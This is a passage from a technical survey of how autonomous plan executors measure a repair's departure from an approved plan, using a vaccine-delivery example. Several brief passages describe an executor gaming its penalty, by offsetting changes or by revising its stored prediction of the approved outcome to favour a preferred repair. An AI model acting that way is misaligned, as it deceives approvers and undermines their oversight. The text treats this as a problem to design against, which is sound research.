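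Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues later found a fault in the stepwise version. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020), they describe an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase. The agent receives the stepwise penalty when it opens the door, whether or not it closes it afterwards. Once the door is open, the baseline already includes the broken vase, so the agent has no reason to close the door. Krakovna and colleagues recommend running the baseline from the beginning. Lindner and colleagues reply that this brings back the bad kind of offsetting along with the good, and conclude that the field needs a new baseline.

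None of these researchers proposed using the approved plan's predicted outcome as a baseline. Doing so extends their work to plan repair and departs from their intention. In Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper, the baseline represents what happens by default, which need not be safe or effective, whereas an approved plan is supposed to be both. This answers one of Lindner and colleagues' complaints, that doing nothing can be disastrous, for example when the agent is driving on a motorway. They mention, as one option, a baseline that experts know to be safe. Designing one takes time, but some of that work is already done when a plan has been approved.

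The extension still has the older problems. After Repair B, the executor could drive van 2 back to D and have someone tow van 1 to C, which would reduce the outcome difference from 5 to 1 without benefiting anyone. If a colleague borrows van 3 during the delivery, the executor can lower its score by fetching the van back. One could add outside changes to the predicted outcome, but the breakdown is itself an outside change. Adding it gives a baseline in which the van is broken but still reaches C. The scores become 2, 4 and 5, and Repair A is now penalised for mending the van. So someone has to decide which outside changes the executor should accept and which it should undo.

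### Means as well as ends

An approver may object to how a repair works even if its outcome is perfect. For example, if the executor finds an unlicensed driver who knows how to start van 1, the final state could still match the approved one in every fact.

Sikes and colleagues answer that a goal can cover what happens along the way if the model contains facts that record it. "An unlicensed driver has driven van 1" stays true once it becomes true, so it appears in the final state. Similarly, "the box has been warm" would reveal a repair that warms the vaccine and chills it again. Another option is to forbid a condition outright. *Classical Planning with Avoid Conditions* (Steinmetz, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) develops search methods for finding plans that keep a given condition false throughout.

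Both replies work only for conditions that somebody has thought of. Recording everything to be safe would defeat the purpose, because if each action left a record that it had happened, these records alone would add 1, 6 and 6 to the three scores, which is the action edit distance again.

### Uncertain and mistaken predictions

The calculations so far assume that each plan has one predictable outcome. In real deliveries, traffic can make two runs of the same plan end differently. Lindner and colleagues point out that comparing single trajectories then mixes the agent's influence with chance. They suggest comparing the probability of each state under the agent's actions with its probability under the baseline, an idea they credit to Armstrong and Levinstein. In 2021, they knew of no one who had built such a penalty.

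The comparison also depends on the distance used between probabilities. A common one, total variation, is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability over all states. When applied to whole states in the delivery, it doesn't distinguish Repairs A, B and C, because all three are at the maximum distance of 1 from the approved plan. The contractor always has a key after Repair A and never after the approved plan, so the two plans have no possible outcome in common. Repairs B and C also share no outcome with the approved plan, because a different van always ends up at C.

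The earth mover's distance avoids this. It pairs the possible outcomes of one plan with those of the other, matching equal amounts of probability, so that the expected number of differing facts is as small as possible. Suppose the chance that the box arrives cold is 98% under the approved plan, 80% after a hasty fix in Repair A, 97% with van 2 and zero with van 3, and that everything else is certain. The distances from the approved plan are then 1.18 for Repair A, 5.01 for van 2 and 5.98 for van 3. Repair A makes a spoiled delivery ten times as likely, up from 2% to 20%, but this adds only 0.18 to its distance. If only the temperature counted, the distances would be 0.18, 0.01 and 0.98, and Repair B, which uses van 2, would be the closest.

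All these probabilities come from a model, usually the executor's own. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, consider incomplete models inevitable for systems operating in the open world. If the executor's model has no fact for temperature, Repairs B and C tie here too, at 5. Once an executor knows which repair it prefers, it could also revise its account of what the approved plan would have achieved.

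Storing the predicted outcome at the time of approval, where the executor cannot edit it, prevents such revisions. It also lets the approver read and correct the prediction. Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati (2024) argue in *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* that an agent working with people needs an approximation of those people's model of the task as well as its own model. But the approximation can also be wrong, and the executor would have to maintain another model.

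Another advantage of outcomes is that people can inspect them without trusting any model. A nurse can check with a thermometer whether the vaccine is cold. But this inspection can only show that a repair was bad after the delivery, when it is too late to stop the executor from choosing it.

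## Counting only what people relied on

The measures so far count actions, causal links, states or final facts. Most of them put Repair B at some distance from the approved plan because van 2 makes the trip instead of van 1, but this difference harms nobody if nobody was relying on van 1. This suggests another view, that resembling an old plan has no value in itself and a change matters only if someone had relied on what it changes.

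The relied-on conditions are what the approver checked or assumed before authorising the plan. Other people may also make arrangements once they hear of the plan. For example, a nurse at the clinic might book patients for the afternoon because she expects the vaccine at noon. The vaccine's arrival at noon is then a commitment, even if the approver has never heard of her patients.

### Commitments in place of resemblance

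In a short paper for the planning conference ICAPS (*Poster Session*, 2005), Cushing and Kambhampati argue that researchers had confused reusing an old plan to save computing time with replanning after a failure, when other people may already have acted on the plan and changing it can cause problems. Kambhampati had helped build PRIAR, which tries to change an old plan as little as possible, but he and Cushing called minimal change "a crude heuristic for respecting commitments".

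Their examples concern Romeo, a traveller whose digital assistant plans his trips. He is on his way to a conference in Los Angeles when the hotel burns down and the organisers cancel the event. If he has arranged to meet his friend Bob there, keeping the old plan gets him to the meeting. But a planner that rewards similarity sends him to Los Angeles whether or not he has arranged to meet anyone. Even if he has arranged to meet Bob, the drive and a new hotel may cost more than cancelling would.

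Keeping the new plan similar to the old one can also break a commitment. In another example, Romeo is taking a walking tour of the city and has agreed to meet Bob at the California Science Center at noon. He has forgotten his sneakers, and in dress shoes he will walk at most 500 metres to any one destination. If no sight on the tour is that close to the Science Center, he can't get there using the walks in the old plan. He has to change the plan to keep the appointment, and a planner that saves as much of the tour as possible would often make him miss it.

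Cushing and Kambhampati ran no experiments, so the examples show that similarity can mislead, but not how often it does. They accept that similarity might work well in practice, but they argue that nobody can find out without first saying what it is supposed to approximate.

Cushing and Kambhampati also question the usual way of describing a failure, as a change in the state or the goal. Suppose Romeo's car doesn't start and the model has no fact for whether it works. In the model, the state and the goal haven't changed, so the old plan still counts as valid. It is also the minimal repair, at distance zero, and the executor could keep trying it indefinitely. Cushing and Kambhampati would instead change the model's description of the action, so that driving this car no longer moves anyone. The delivery example avoids this problem only because its model includes "van 1 in working order".

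### A sum of penalties

Cushing and Kambhampati define a commitment as a condition with a reward for meeting it. If K is the list of commitments and r_c is the reward for condition c, the utility of a repair R is

U(R) = (sum of r_c over the conditions in K that R keeps) − cost(R)

The ordinary goals can carry rewards too, but every valid repair meets them. The rewards for all the conditions in K add up to the same total for every repair, so the repair with the highest utility is also the one with the lowest value of

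(sum of r_c over the conditions in K that R breaks) + cost(R)

Leaving out the cost gives a measure of departure from what people relied on. With a weight w_c for each condition, it is

penalty(K, R) = Σ w_c × broken(c, R)

where the sum runs over K, and broken(c, R) is 1 if R breaks c and 0 if R keeps it.

The approved plan does not appear in this formula. It matters only because it led people to count on the conditions in K, so a repair that shares no action with it can still score 0. Successive repairs cannot gradually drift from these conditions either, because the executor checks each version against the same list. The list can grow without any change to the plan, though. For example, an hour after the approval, the nurse may book her patients, which adds a condition.

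Talamadupula, Smith and colleagues, in *A Theory of Intra-Agent Replanning*, describe four ways in which a plan creates commitments:

- it changes the world in which others have to plan
- others base their own plans on parts of it
- it comes with deadlines or limits on cost
- someone has paid in advance to make it possible, for example by buying a non-refundable ticket

Talamadupula and colleagues give the example of a traveller who flies from Phoenix to Los Angeles with a long stop in Las Vegas, where a friend plans to meet her at the airport. If a cheaper fare turns up, the friend still needs the meeting to take place, even if the rest of the itinerary changes. They therefore write commitments as conditions on the state of the world, attaching rewards to conditions that are opportunities and penalties to those that are liabilities.

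If the sum still includes cost, Repair C's lower cost can again outweigh the harm of letting the vaccine get warm. Cushing and Kambhampati allow an infinite reward, which makes a condition compulsory, and keeping the vaccine cold is an obvious use for it.

### Two approvers of the same plan

Suppose the delivery plan could have gone to either of two approvers. The first relied on the box arriving, its arriving cold, the clinic getting notice, and no outsider holding a depot key. The second relied on the box arriving, the clinic getting notice, and van 1 carrying the box, since its driver was the only one this approver had cleared to carry medicines. Each condition has a weight of 1.

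| | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broken for the first approver | no outsider holds a key | none | box arrives cold |
| First approver's penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Broken for the second approver | none | van 1 carries the box | van 1 carries the box |
| Second approver's penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repair B is best for the first approver and Repair A for the second. The plan, the repairs and the model of the world are the same in both cases. A measure that uses only these gives each repair a single distance, whether it compares actions, links or states, so it can't rank B first for one approver and A first for the other. To do that, it would need information about the approver.

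With equal weights, a warm box and a depot key again count as equally bad. The first approver would probably mind the warm box more, since the depot can change its locks, but only the approver can say how much more.

The wording of a condition also matters. The second approver cares about who drives, and "van 1 carries the box" is a stand-in for that. If the cleared driver could take van 2, Repair B would break the condition as written even though it met the approver's concern. If a stranger drove van 1, Repair A would meet the condition even though the approver had not cleared the driver. The wording "a driver I have cleared carries the box" would give the right result in both cases.

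### Reusing what the old plan booked

An executor often doesn't know who relies on which parts of its plan. For such cases, *Plan Commitment* (Babli, Sapena and Onaindia, 2023) proposes reusing the objects in the old plan, such as vehicles and tools, because others may have arranged to use them too. The proposal is for agents that share an environment but keep their goals private and announce only a few facts when they first plan.

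Their distance compares each new action with each old one. The overlap between the two is the sum of these points:

- for each object in the old action, 1 if the new action uses it, 0.5 if the new action uses another object of the same type, and 0 otherwise
- 1 more if both are the same kind of action, such as two drives

The total is the number of distinct objects and action names in the pair. The distance between the two actions is 1 − overlap/total. Each action in the new plan is scored by its distance to the closest action in the old plan, and the plan commitment distance is the average of these scores.

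Repair B's load(box, van 2) is closest to load(box, van 1) in the old plan. The overlap is 1 for the box, 0.5 for the van and 1 for the action name, which adds up to 2.5. The total is 4, for one box, two vans and one action name, so the distance is 1 − 2.5/4 = 0.375. The distance is also 0.375 for unloading, 0.5 for driving and 0 for notify, so Repair B's average is 0.31. Repair A scores 0.13, because its one new action, fix(van 1), uses a van from the old plan. Repair C ties with B if all vans have the same type, and scores 0.42 if refrigerated vans have their own type. Repair A therefore has the lowest score, which suits the second approver but not the first.

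When the distance is averaged over the new plan, dropping an old step adds nothing to it, and adding redundant copies of old steps lowers it. Babli and colleagues found that their planner sometimes produced overlong plans for this reason, so they made it alternate between searching for a plan with a small distance and searching for a short one.

One of their examples shows why objects might matter more than actions. An agent is due to deliver a package by van and has announced that the van will be in a certain city at time 500. A second agent plans to take the van on to a village that trucks can't reach. The first agent then loses its driver and finds that the van is in a nearby village. Switching to a truck gives an action edit distance of 10, while fetching the van gives 14, so this measure favours the truck. But if the first agent takes the truck, the second loses 368 units of time because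 it has to go and find the van. The plan commitment distance favours fetching the van, by 0.40 to 0.57.

Babli and colleagues ran 20 randomly generated trials in each of three domains: package delivery, planetary rovers that share tools, and robots moving between locked rooms. In every trial the first agent's plan failed, and the researchers recorded how its new plan affected a second agent. The table gives the results for replanning from scratch, repair that keeps actions, and repair that keeps objects, in that order.

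| Domain | Trials in which the second agent's plan failed | Average time the second agent lost | Average time the first agent lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delivery | 17 / 16 / 7 | 416 / 746 / 95 | 35 / 54 / 134 |
| Rovers | 12 / 12 / 12 | 14 / 16 / 2 | 2 / 2 / 6 |
| Locked rooms | 13 / 13 / 0 | 333 / 333 / 0 | 20 / 20 / 65 |

In the delivery trials, keeping objects instead of actions added about 80 units of time for the first agent and saved the second about 650. With the rovers, it prevented no failures, but the second agent recovered faster.

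These differences are large, but the researchers designed the domains so that one agent's repair could disturb the other. They also used a different planner for each method, so some of the gap may come from the planners. The planner that kept actions sometimes added many copies of old actions, which made its plans longer. The advantage also depends on the second agent relying on the first. In four of the 20 delivery trials, keeping objects lost time overall compared with replanning, and Babli and colleagues attribute this to the absence of such a dependency.

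The method also has no list of commitments. In the example with the van, the second agent needed the van but not the first agent's driver, yet the distance weights both equally. Babli and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the objects that matter to others, but don't say how an agent would identify them. They also argue that keeping objects would spare human users confusion and a feeling of lost control, but no users took part in the trials.

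### A price on every changed action

*When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon* (Tewari, 2026) puts a price on other people's dependence on a plan. The paper is a single-author preprint dated November 2026. Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an AI investment firm, and discloses that he may hold investments that the subject affects.

In the model, a disruption damages a share d of the n actions still to come. The damage includes the actions that can no longer run and every action that depends on them. The agent can repair the plan, replan from scratch, or abandon the goal for a fixed payoff, for example by passing the problem to a person. The first two options are worth

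repair: V − Δ(d) − c_R(d) − σ × (distance from the old plan after repair)

replan: V − c_P − σ × (distance from the old plan after replanning)

V is the value of the best plan now available, and Δ(d) is how much worse the repaired plan is than that plan. The losses from computing and delay are c_R(d) for repair and c_P for replanning. The distance is the symmetric difference in actions, and σ is the loss that each changed action causes to everyone who depends on the plan.

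Tewari assumes that as the damage gets deeper, repair costs more, gives a worse plan and changes more actions, though never more than replanning would. The advantage of repair then shrinks steadily as d grows, so there is at most one point where replanning becomes better. A higher price moves this point up. Tewari's illustrations use a plan of 30 actions and a replanning cost of 3, and give the following thresholds if abandoning the goal is not an option:

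| Price per changed action | Repair is better if the damaged share is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 32% |
| 0.10 | 47% |
| 0.25 | 65% |
| 0.67 or more | no limit |

How far the damage spreads depends on the structure of the plan. In the approved delivery, unloading depends on both loading and driving, and notify depends on unloading. (Loading has to come before driving, but driving doesn't need anything that loading produces.)

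| Action that fails | Actions that depend on it | Actions affected |
|---|---|---|
| load(box, van 1) | unload, notify | 3 |
| drive(van 1) | unload, notify | 3 |
| unload(box, van 1) | notify | 2 |
| notify | none | 1 |

If each action is equally likely to fail, the average number affected is 9/4, or 2.25. Tewari's general formula for a single failure is

expected number of affected actions = 1 + R/n

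where R is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other, directly or through other actions. The delivery has five such pairs and four actions, so the formula also gives 1 + 5/4 = 2.25. The 1 stands for the failed action itself, and R/n is the average number of actions that depend on it.

In a plan of 30 actions that each depend on the one before, a failure affects 15.5 actions on average, or 52% of the plan. If the same 30 actions form three separate chains of ten, the average is 5.5, or 18%. At a price of 0 in the table above, 52% damage would call for replanning and 18% for repair. Tewari warns that the count is a worst case, because a failed action may have a substitute that does the same job. For example, Van 1's breakdown affects three of the four actions in the delivery, but one call to a contractor saves all three.

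Tewari then asks what happens if replanning costs nothing, which is roughly where cheap language models are taking it. In the 30-action example, repairing damage of 30% costs 2.73 in effort and lost quality. That is less than 3, so repair wins even if nobody minds the changes. If replanning is free, repair wins only when the price per changed action is at least 0.13. With no price at all, the agent should replan after every disturbance, however small. Tewari concludes that once replanning is free, only other people's dependence on a plan justifies keeping it. (There is an exception for small repairs that cost nothing and leave the plan just as good.)

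The conclusion follows from the assumptions, including that a successful replan finds the best available plan. A new plan may also reintroduce mistakes that a reviewer had already removed from the old one. Tewari partly accounts for this by including oversight in the price.

To check the mathematics, Tewari ran about 1.6 million evaluations of the model on random inputs and found no violations of the claimed results. This tests only the algebra, because the study included no deployed agents. The study also doesn't measure the price, which the agent's operator has to set.

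The model also applies the same penalty to every changed action, whoever depends on it. The total is one unit of σ for Repair A and six each for Repairs B and C. The only repair that breaks nothing for the first approver therefore receives the full six-unit penalty.

One could penalise broken conditions instead, but repair might then no longer disturb people less than replanning. Mending van 1 keeps the old plan and breaks one of the first approver's conditions, while a new plan with van 2 breaks none. A higher penalty would then favour the larger change, and Tewari's threshold need not exist. So even when replanning takes no effort, there is a reason to keep what other people depend on, which may mean replacing most of the plan.

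### Recording what the approver relied on

A penalty for broken conditions requires a record of the conditions, and an approver is unlikely to write logical formulas. Myers and Lee (1999), in *Generating Qualitatively Different Plans through Metatheoretic Biases*, use a vocabulary that could help. They call it a domain metatheory, and it describes the parts of a planning model in terms of the differences that people care about. It has three elements:

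- A role is the capacity in which a plan uses something, such as the carrier or the destination of a trip.
- A feature distinguishes one way of doing a task from the others, such as travelling by air, land or water.
- A measure ranks the options by some standard. By comfort, for example, a hotel ranks above a motel and a motel above a campsite.

Myers and Lee wanted to offer users a choice of plans that differed in more than trivial ways. Myers (2006), in *Metatheoretic Plan Summarization and Comparison*, uses a metatheory to summarise a single plan, compare two plans, and analyse a whole collection. For the delivery, such a comparison might read:

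| | Approved plan | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle (role) | van 1 | van 1 | van 2 | van 3 |
| Cooling (feature) | refrigerated | refrigerated | refrigerated | unrefrigerated |
| People with access (feature) | staff | staff and a contractor | staff | staff |

When a plan comes up for approval, the approver could mark the lines that matter to them. The first approver would mark cooling and access, and the second would mark the vehicle. Adding the goal to each approver's marks gives the two lists of conditions used above, and neither approver has to think of refrigeration unprompted.

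Measures let a condition set a minimum instead of requiring a match. If the depot ranks its vehicles by how well they keep a box cold, the condition can be that the new vehicle ranks no lower than van 1, so a better van would carry no penalty. An ordinary distance would count the improvement as a departure. So would the distance Myers and Lee use to measure variety. They score each plan from 0 to 1 on criteria such as cost and time, and take the straight-line distance between the scores, so a saving counts as much as an equal extra expense.

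Users can also choose from a list of plan properties, which are yes-or-no statements about a whole plan, such as "van 1 carries the box" or "no outsider holds a key at the end". A planner can therefore work out which combinations are possible. Suppose a third approver relies on everything the other two relied on. After the breakdown, van 1 cannot drive until someone fixes it, and in this model fixing it always gives the contractor a key, so no valid repair has both properties. The executor can report the conflict and let the approver choose, instead of settling it with weights that nobody had thought about.

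All of these records depend on what the modeller included. If the metatheory has no line for access, the approver has nothing to mark.

### When the list is incomplete

People cannot list everything they assumed, and Myers and Lee observe that the criteria people use to judge plans are hard to elicit and often subjective. The second approver's list, for example, omits temperature. If van 1 could not be fixed, Repairs B and C would tie at a distance of 1, and an executor that broke ties by cost would choose the one that leaves the vaccine warm.

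A general distance measure could cover what the list leaves out. The executor would first find the repairs with the smallest penalty for broken conditions, then break any tie by choosing the one closest to the approved plan. Talamadupula and colleagues combine both considerations in a single objective that penalizes broken commitments and each old action the new plan omits. They note that the results are sensitive to the size of the rewards and penalties.

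The delivery example shows how sensitive the choice of repair is to the weight given to changed actions. Suppose each of the first approver's conditions that a repair breaks adds 1 to its total, and each changed action adds ε. The totals are then 1 + ε for Repair A, 6ε for B and 1 + 6ε for C. Repair B has the lowest total if ε is below 0.2. Above that, A wins, and the executor gives a contractor a key that the approver had explicitly ruled out, just to keep three lines of text. Using the general measure only to break ties avoids this.

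Tie-breaking can still go wrong. Suppose the first approver forgets to mention the key. Repairs A and B then break no conditions on the list, and C breaks one.

| Situation | Tied repairs | Fewest changed actions | Smallest outcome difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First approver forgot the key | A and B | A (1 against 6) | A (1 against 5) |
| Second approver forgot the cold, and van 1 is beyond repair | B and C | still tied (6 each) | B (5 against 6) |

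In the second row, comparing outcomes protects the vaccine, provided that the model includes "box cold". In the first row, both fallbacks lead to the repair that the approver would have refused, because the key involves only one fact and one action, while changing the van alters several of each. A fallback protects a forgotten condition only if breaking that condition also happens to greatly change the plan or its outcome.

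The same comparison is more useful for deciding what to ask the approver. Repair A's outcome differs from the approved one only in the contractor's key, and an approver who forgot to list that fact may well object on seeing the change. The executor could therefore stop and ask whenever a repair changes a fact that nobody has marked as important or unimportant. For Repair B, that would mean up to five questions, four about where vans are parked and one about a breakdown that the approver may already know about. The approver could dismiss van positions once for all future repairs, unless someone is counting on them, like the dispatcher who needs a refrigerated van that afternoon.

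## Whether one measure can stand in for another

The choice of measure would matter little if a repair that is close to the approved plan by one measure were also close by the others. An executor could then count changed actions, which is easy, and trust that the states, the outcome and the conditions people relied on had changed just as little. At first sight the delivery's scores support this:

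| Measure | Repair A | Repair B | Repair C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changed actions | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Causal links | 0.27 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| States passed through | 0.42 | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| Outcome difference | 1 | 5 | 6 |
| First approver's penalty | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Second approver's penalty | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Repair A ranks first by actions, causal links, states and outcomes. But these four results are hardly independent, because all four measures count the switch to another van, most of them several times. Ignoring van names reverses the order for actions and causal links. The agreement also doesn't help the first approver, because only Repair B breaks nothing for them.

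Three repairs of one plan cannot show how often measures disagree. Finding that out requires an experiment in which a planner repairs many plans, minimising a different measure each time.

### A test in a simulated warehouse

Talamadupula, Smith and Kambhampati (2014), in *The Metrics Matter! On the Incompatibility of Different Flavors of Replanning*, tested experimentally whether one measure can stand in for another. Researchers had given several reasons for taking an old plan into account, and the paper suggests that the field implicitly believed the differences between these reasons were unimportant, so that a method built for one purpose would serve the others.

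To compare the methods, they describe replanning as ordinary planning under constraints from the old plan. The old plan led from an initial state I to goals G. The world then changes, so the planner faces a new state I′ and possibly new goals G′. It has to solve this new problem while respecting a set of constraints, ψ, that the old plan leaves behind. Three models of replanning differ only in what ψ contains:

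- Restart: ψ is empty, and the planner may ignore the old plan.
- Similarity: ψ asks the new plan to keep the old plan's actions.
- Commitments: ψ asks the new plan to bring about the facts that other agents were counting on.

Talamadupula and colleagues give three reasons for wanting a new plan to be similar to the old one, all of which concern the work of checking a changed plan. First, other agents may have based their own plans on the old actions, so changes have to be communicated to them. Second, changes may need explaining, for example to a human supervisor. Third, the model of the world may be incomplete, in which case a new plan needs extra simulation or computation to compensate.

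Communication and explanation call for different counts. Only removed actions need to be communicated, so that count is |P \ R|. A supervisor will want additions explained too, so the count for explanation is the size of the symmetric difference. Repair A leaves no actions to communicate and one to explain, while Repair B leaves three to communicate and six to explain. In the delivery example, perhaps the best argument for similarity is that the model may be incomplete. If it omits temperature, keeping van 1 preserves something that the approver knew and the executor could not have worked out.

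The experiment needed one planner that could work under all three models, so Talamadupula and colleagues translated the constraints into soft goals, which a planner may leave unmet at a penalty:

1. For each action in the old plan, they add a fact that means "this action has been carried out" and a copy of the action that makes this fact true.
2. For each fact that other agents count on, they add a fact that means "this has been achieved", again with copies of the actions that bring it about.
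3. They make the new facts soft goals. Each one that the new plan misses costs 1.

Ordinary goals would be too strict, because the change in the world may have made some old actions or commitments impossible. The similarity model uses the soft goals from step 1, and the commitments model uses those from step 2. Unlike RESA, the similarity model penalizes only missing actions, although the researchers also report the symmetric difference of the results.

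The test is set in an invented warehouse. Forklifts take packages off shelves, transports carry them between squares on the floor, and packagers pack them. A package can fall off its carrier, in which case a forklift has to come to that square and pick it up. A carrier can also break down, in which case a tow-truck has to take it to the garage. Four kinds of fact count as commitments: a forklift holding a package, a package being on a transport, a tow-truck towing a carrier, and a packager having received a package. The test has 48 generated problems, four for each number of packages from 1 to 12.

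Each model did best by its own standard. Restart found plans in orders of magnitude less time, whereas the similarity model was very slow even on small problems. The new plans were not much longer than the old ones, so most of the extra time seems to have gone into optimising the measure. The similarity model stayed closest to the old plan by either count of actions, but it generally broke the most commitments, even more than restart, which did not use the old plan.

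### How staying close can break more commitments

Talamadupula and colleagues explain this result by noting that no repair can keep the whole old plan. A plan similar to the old one drops only a few actions, but those may be the ones that created the commitments.

For example, suppose the old plan has four actions left. A forklift loads a package onto transport 2 at square 5, and the transport drives to square 6, drives to square 7 and delivers the package there. But before loading, the forklift drops the package at square 8. The planner can either send transport 2 to square 8 to load the package and deliver it as planned, or have the forklift carry the package to square 7 while transport 2 drives its old route empty.

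| | Transport 2 fetches the package | Forklift carries it, transport 2 drives empty |
|---|---|---|
| Old actions kept | 1 of 4 | 2 of 4 |
| "Package on transport 2" | kept | broken |
| "Packager has received the package" | kept | kept |

Counting actions favours the plan with the empty transport. The two drives still match the original plan, although they no longer serve their purpose. Loading at square 8 counts as a new action, even though it produces exactly the fact that someone was waiting for.

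The researchers also suggest that some actions survive but no longer fulfil their commitments, because the world has changed. This is easy to imagine in a real warehouse, but it is hard to reconcile with their translation, in which a given action always achieves the same facts. In the experiment, the lost actions are probably the better explanation.

The evidence is limited to one invented domain and one planner, SGPlan5, which does not guarantee the best plan. Every commitment carried the same penalty, so the penalties did not distinguish packages that mattered from those that did not. Runs that exceeded the 90-minute limit contributed no data. The study left out causal-link similarity for reasons of space, so the results don't show whether keeping the reasons for steps would protect commitments better than keeping the steps.

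The experiment's list of commitments also differs from what an approver relies on. The experiment generates the list automatically from facts that the old plan's actions make true, whether or not anyone cares about them. "Box cold" could never appear on the list, because it is true from the start and no action produces it.

The package-delivery trials by Babli and colleagues gave a similar result, with the second agent losing more time when repair kept actions than when planning started from scratch. Two groups have now found that keeping actions can be worse for other agents than ignoring the old plan, so the action count cannot automatically stand in for commitments. Neither experiment tested whether similar plans are easier to explain or check, so Talamadupula and colleagues' reasons for favoring similarity may still hold.

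### Measures made for keeping plans apart

Several of the measures come from diverse planning, where, unlike in minimal repair, a larger distance is better. Srivastava, Nguyen and colleagues (2007) proposed distance functions that need no knowledge of the domain, so that planners could return a varied set of plans. Nguyen and colleagues later developed the versions based on actions, causal links and states.

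They consider a user whose preferences the planner doesn't know, and assume that plans which differ in their actions, links or states are less likely to be equally attractive to that user. Suppose the user likes two of five plans best, two others less and the last one least. If the planner shows two plans that the user likes equally, the chance that they are favourites is 1/2. If it shows two that the user likes to different degrees, the chance that one is a favourite is 3/4. Showing varied plans therefore makes it more likely that the user sees a favourite.

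Plan repair needs a different assumption, that plans a small distance apart are about equally acceptable. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that plans with similar actions, links or states will tend to be close in the features users care about, but they don't test this on people. A tendency is also a weaker basis for repair than for generating varied plans, because someone who receives five options can ignore a near copy, while an executor that minimises distance picks one repair, possibly with nobody supervising.

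The consequences of a mistaken distance differ accordingly. If a measure overstates the difference between two plans, as the action count does with Repair B, a diverse planner offers a redundant option, while an executor passes over a harmless repair. If a measure understates the difference, a diverse planner leaves out an option someone might have liked, while an executor may carry out Repair C.

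The planner LPG needs only a small software change to switch between finding different plans and repairing an existing one. Nguyen and colleagues modified it to penalise actions that would bring the new plan closer to a reference plan. Fox and colleagues had made a very similar change to repair plans, but penalised actions that would take the new plan further from the reference. The ease of reversing the penalty doesn't show that a measure good at finding different plans is also good at recognising harmless changes.

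Nguyen and colleagues checked how the measures relate. On six delivery problems, they had a planner find sets of plans that were a required distance apart by one measure, then scored the same sets by the other two. The table gives the average ratio of each score to the distance by the measure used in planning.

| Measure used to keep plans apart | Ratio by actions | Ratio by states | Ratio by causal links |
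|---|---|---|---|
| Actions | 1 | 1.26 | 1.99 |
| States | 0.49 | 1 | 0.88 |
| Causal links | 0.46 | 0.94 | 1 |

Plans that were far apart in their actions were even further apart in their states and links, but plans that were far apart in their states or links were only about half as far apart in their actions. The researchers explain that different actions usually cause different states and causal structures.

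If plans with very different actions usually pass through very different states, then plans with similar states usually have similar actions. For repair, an executor that counts actions needs the converse, that plans with similar actions usually pass through similar states. The experiment wasn't designed to test this, because it forced plans to differ. The averages can also hide large differences between repairs. In the delivery, the state distance is 2.1 times the normalised action distance for Repair A but only 0.56 times for Repair B. The three rows also cover different sets of solved problems, because action distance was the hardest to enforce.

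Bryce's finding that a large landmark distance usually comes with a large action distance is more useful here. It implies that plans with similar actions should usually satisfy similar landmarks. A small action count is therefore some evidence that two plans reach the goal by a similar route, though it gives no assurance about the cold or the key.

Two measures can also give very different distances for the same pair of plans. In the example from Nguyen and colleagues where the plans share no actions, the state distance falls from 0.72 to 0.5 if the shorter plan is treated as staying in its last state until the longer one ends. An executor with a limit of 0.6 would then accept a change that it would reject under the action distance or the original state formula. However, switching measures changes which repair is chosen only if it reverses the order of two candidates.

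### The same plan with two different changes

Abdelwahed and colleagues supply such a reversal, although they present it as two separate comparisons. Both start from the same plan of 15 actions for moving three crates with a truck and several hoists. One comparison is the change of truck described earlier. In the other, the truck stays the same, but a hoist that had put its crate down in the tenth step now holds it until the last. If we treat the shared plan as the approved one and convert the published similarities into distances, the result is:

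| Measure | Another truck | One crate put down last |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | 0.75 | 0 |
| Groups of dependent actions | 0.86 | 0.29 |
| States | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Order and timing of the goals | 0 | 0.33 |

Putting the crate down late has a distance of zero under a measure that compares actions, and changing the truck has a distance of zero under one that compares the order and timing of the goals. A measure that compares states gives the two changes almost the same distance. Both changes leave the plan valid and at the same cost, so an executor told to make the minimal change would choose differently depending on the measure.

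An approver could reasonably prefer either measure. Someone who had inspected the first truck would mind switching to another, and someone responsible for safety might mind a crate hanging from a hoist while other work goes on. Abdelwahed and colleagues consider the plans with different trucks essentially the same, but they say it is subjective whether such plans should count as identical.

They call the action count structural because it uses only the text of the plan, and the goal measure semantic because it uses what the plan achieves. The group-based measure was a second attempt to go beyond the text. It sorts a plan into groups of dependent actions and compares the groups, so it can distinguish plans that contain the same actions in a different order. But the groups still contain the names of particular trucks, and the researchers concede that the measure performed worse than they had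 expected.

For future work, they propose combining the two kinds of measure, for example the goal measure with the action count. They give no formula and do not test the combination. With a weighted average, the obvious choice, the weight would determine which repair counts as smaller. If w is the weight on actions and 1 − w the weight on goals, changing the truck scores 0.75w and delaying the crate scores 0.33(1 − w). Changing the truck is the smaller repair if w is below about 0.31, and delaying the crate is smaller if w is above that.

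### Superfluous actions

Measures can also agree and still fail, because they share a weakness. In *Evaluating Diversity In Classical Planning*, Roberts, Howe and Ray (2014) found that two common ways of scoring a set of plans, the average symmetric difference and its normalised form, do not expose near duplicates. A planner can take a short plan, add a pointless loop such as lifting a crate and dropping it again, and receive credit for a new plan.

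They therefore added a test of uniqueness, which discards a plan if it only pads or reorders another, and a parsimony ratio:

parsimony = length of the shortest valid plan that uses only this plan's actions / length of this plan

A ratio of 1 means no shorter plan is available from the same actions. The search for the shortest plan used only those actions and was limited to two hours, because finding that plan is as hard as planning itself in the worst case.

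On the Depot problems, a version of Nguyen and colleagues' LPG-d that searches for plans with a large action distance produced 18,038 plans, nearly all of them unique. But their average parsimony was 0.53 where the researchers could calculate it, so almost half of a typical plan was unnecessary. Another planner, which guided its search by a weighted sum of distance and estimated remaining effort, produced 1,848 plans for the Depot problems it solved, but only 54 of those plans were unique.

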